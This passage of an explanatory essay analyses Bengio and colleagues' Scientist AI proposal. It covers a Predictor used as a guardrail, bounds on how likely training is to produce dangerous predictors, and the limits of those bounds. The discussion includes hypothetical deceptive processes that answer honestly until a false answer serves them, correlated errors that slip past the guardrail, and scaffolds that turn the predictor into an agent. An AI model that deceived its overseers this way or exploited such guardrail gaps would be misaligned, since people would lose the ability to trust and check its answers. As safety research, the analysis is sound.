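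Bengio and colleagues avoid this by making the published forecast part of the question. The Predictor estimates how likely the bank is to fail if the scaffold publishes 5%, if it publishes 99%, and if it publishes nothing. Each question has one correct answer under the posterior, so the Predictor does not choose between outcomes.

The scaffold then searches for a consistent forecast, one that the Predictor would still give after taking the forecast's publication into account. If there are several, as with the bank, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. If there are none, it can publish the forecast that comes closest to being consistent.

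This seems a good answer in principle. The choice between saving the bank and ruining it still has to be made, but it is now made in code that people can read. The hard part is getting the hypothetical answers right. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that nobody can learn what causes what without either acting or making causal assumptions. This is less of a problem for drugs or bridges, because the data would include experiments that people have already done. But those experiments did not involve the Predictor's own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases of self-fulfilling prediction and adding the results to the data. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately an open problem.

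### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

If training reached the posterior exactly, the system would be safe as long as the posterior was safe to use behind the guardrail. But real training stops before that point, so the safety argument also has to cover imperfect predictors.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing an answer. The calculation covers the whole period of use and uses posterior probabilities. The definition does not mention intentions, so a predictor can be dangerous because of a hidden goal or ordinary errors.

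The argument is about harms that can get past the guardrail only if the predictor repeatedly underestimates the risk on the questions that matter. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to winning a game of Go by playing at random. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of winning.

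The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that will approve all 10,000 messages is only 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure as an illustration, and their proof does not assume independence.

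Go also shows that training can find extremely rare networks if its signal leads to them. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that play Go at a superhuman level, although almost no random policy does. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that even a very small language model is far rarer than 1 in 10^20,000 among random networks, yet training routinely produces such models. The rarity of dangerous predictors is therefore not enough for the safety argument, which also needs the premise that nothing in training leads towards them.

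### What the main bound proves

To combine the two premises, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at the start, when the weights are random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training:

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

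The bound holds because the overall probability is an average of the probabilities within the bands, weighted by how often training lands in each band. Each of those probabilities is at most C × R, so their average is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument uses bands because training is supposed to favour predictors with low loss. It only requires that training does not strongly favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with a similar loss.

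The proof does not use Bayes' rule or consequence-invariance, so the same inequality would hold even for a system trained by reinforcement learning to cause the harm, although C would be enormous. The bound is reassuring only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not confirm the claim.

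The table shows what each part of the proposal contributes to the safety argument.

| Part | Contribution | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian target | Determines the answers that training aims for, from the prior and data alone | Whether the posterior recognises the hazard, and what happens before training gets there |
| Consequence-invariant training | Removes any direct reward for steering events, which is the reason to expect a small C | Accidental links between dangerous behaviour and features that training does reward |
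| Rarity assumption | Gives a reason to expect a small R | Errors that share a cause |

Aiming for the posterior and keeping the training signal consequence-invariant are separate requirements. A predictor that gives every statement a 50% chance is consequence-invariant but useless. Developers could also aim for the posterior but break consequence-invariance by choosing between saved versions of the predictor based on their errors in use. We could not tell from the description "approximately Bayesian" whether the Predictor's training had been consequence-invariant.

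### Errors with a common cause

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric reason to expect that R is small. A predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are 1,000 dimensions, a harmful plan depends on 10 of them, and the arrow points in a random direction, then those 10 dimensions account for 1% of the arrow's squared length on average. The chance that they account for at least half is below 10^−140.

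Real networks apply what they have learned to many questions at once, so they do not make errors in random directions. In the emergent misalignment experiments, for example, training on insecure code changed a model's answers to many unrelated questions. Suppose the chatbot harms people through flattery, and 1% of predictors learn the false rule that flattering messages are harmless. Each of those predictors could approve all 10,000 critical messages, so the fraction of dangerous predictors would be about 1% instead of 10^−20,000.

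Bengio and colleagues reply that even a systematic error must be rare among predictors with similar loss, and that there is no reason to expect training to favour it. They acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors barely affect the training loss. This could easily happen when the loss is an average, because large errors on rare questions may barely change it.

The proposal requires developers to give safety questions a minimum weight in training, which should help. But this still looks like the weakest part of the argument, because the Predictor needs to generalise from one question to many to be useful, and the same ability would spread its mistakes.

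### Questions that nobody can check

A network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. For example, Friedl and colleagues' code checker could learn to predict what the engineer will say instead of reporting whether the code is correct. Contextualisation gives these two questions different forms, so a user can ask specifically whether the code is correct.

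If a bug is too subtle for anyone to notice, no training example shows that the code is incorrect. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to interpret "correct" properly anyway, because a single consistent meaning is the simplest way to explain proofs, program outputs, paraphrases and conflicting claims. Any other meaning should take longer to describe and fit the data less well.

That penalty might be small. "What an excellent engineer would conclude" would also fit nearly all the data and give the wrong answer only for bugs that excellent engineers miss. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of unobserved statements might drift, and he could not completely rule it out.

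As a fallback, Bengio argues that the system might fail to report something it has worked out, but should not be confident and wrong. This would be enough for safety if the guardrail withholds answers when the system is uncertain. The probability of a future harm is itself uncertain, so the user can ask whether the posterior probability of harm is below 1%, a question with a definite answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound under which confident errors become vanishingly rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, which is most of what we would want to know. The bound also allows confident errors on unusual questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They argue that the bound doesn't require a solution, because a hidden process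 in the weights could cause the harms they consider only through a coordinated pattern of errors, which the bound covers.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

Even a perfectly trained Predictor would be unsafe if the posterior were misleading. A prior over all short descriptions of the world includes hypotheses in which an intelligent agent produces the data. Such a hypothesis could predict accurately until a false answer would serve the agent's aims, much like the imitator's hypotheses that switch to reward-seeking after a new event.

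Until the switch, this hypothesis and an honest alternative fit the data equally well, so their relative odds depend only on the prior. If the agent hypothesis takes 10 fewer bits to describe, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour, and better training would bring the Predictor closer to giving the agent's false answers.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, since it has no objective concerning its own answers. They expect hypotheses that could support a complicated harmful plan to make up only a small part of a broad prior. If one came to dominate, they argue, developers could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain its data. They add that if a malicious agent is likely to do harm according to the posterior, the estimated probability of harm will be high, so the guardrail will withhold more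 answers.

The guardrail becomes more cautious only if the hypothesis predicts the harm. If the hypothesis falsely predicts safety, the posterior understates the risk, and so does the guardrail. A predictor that copies this mistake will not count as dangerous, because danger is defined using the same posterior. The bound therefore gives no protection in this case, and the argument depends on assuming that the prior is neutral.

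### Safety relative to the posterior

Ordinary ignorance causes the same problem. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, the posterior may give poisoning a very low probability, and a predictor that helps people make the chemical can still meet the definition of "safe". Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

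An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), aimed for a guarantee about the true risk. It proposes judging an action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If three equally plausible theories put the risk at 1%, 1% and 40%, the average is 14%, but only the 40% figure is sure to be at least as high as the true risk, assuming one of the three theories is right.

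That guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that, for a system used in every domain, checking this condition would mean verifying that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The 2026 bound does not need this condition because it measures danger against the posterior, but for the same reason it guarantees less. The separate argument that the Predictor will be accurate still depends on the prior including a correct model of the world.

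Developers also have to show that the posterior is safe to use over the whole period, since small risks can accumulate. An answer that raised the log odds of harm by 0.01 would pass a guardrail with α set to 0.1, but if the effects of 1,000 such answers added up, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would become 69%.

Another gap is that the paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. If the software marked a false claim as a measurement, the Predictor would treat the claim as a fact. Bengio and colleagues recommend checks on data quality and more cautious answers where such errors are likely. Their analysis excludes deliberate attacks on the data.

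### Turning the predictor into an agent

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the possibility that someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail should withhold such a plan if the Predictor predicts the harm. But a developer could also build an agent around the Predictor by asking it how likely each available action is to achieve some aim, then carrying out the one most likely to succeed.

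The code for this can be very simple. One line that pulls the arm with the higher forecast would turn the bandit forecaster described earlier into the reward maximiser, and changing "higher" to "lower" would make it the minimiser.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system containing the Predictor can be an agent. They want developers to put any goals in the scaffold, where people can inspect them, and to use the Predictor as a guardrail for untrusted agents. Their bound does not cover the safety of these larger systems or deliberate misuse. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that no theorem about training can prevent people from adding a scaffold with other aims. Inspecting the Predictor would not reveal those aims, because they would be in the added code.
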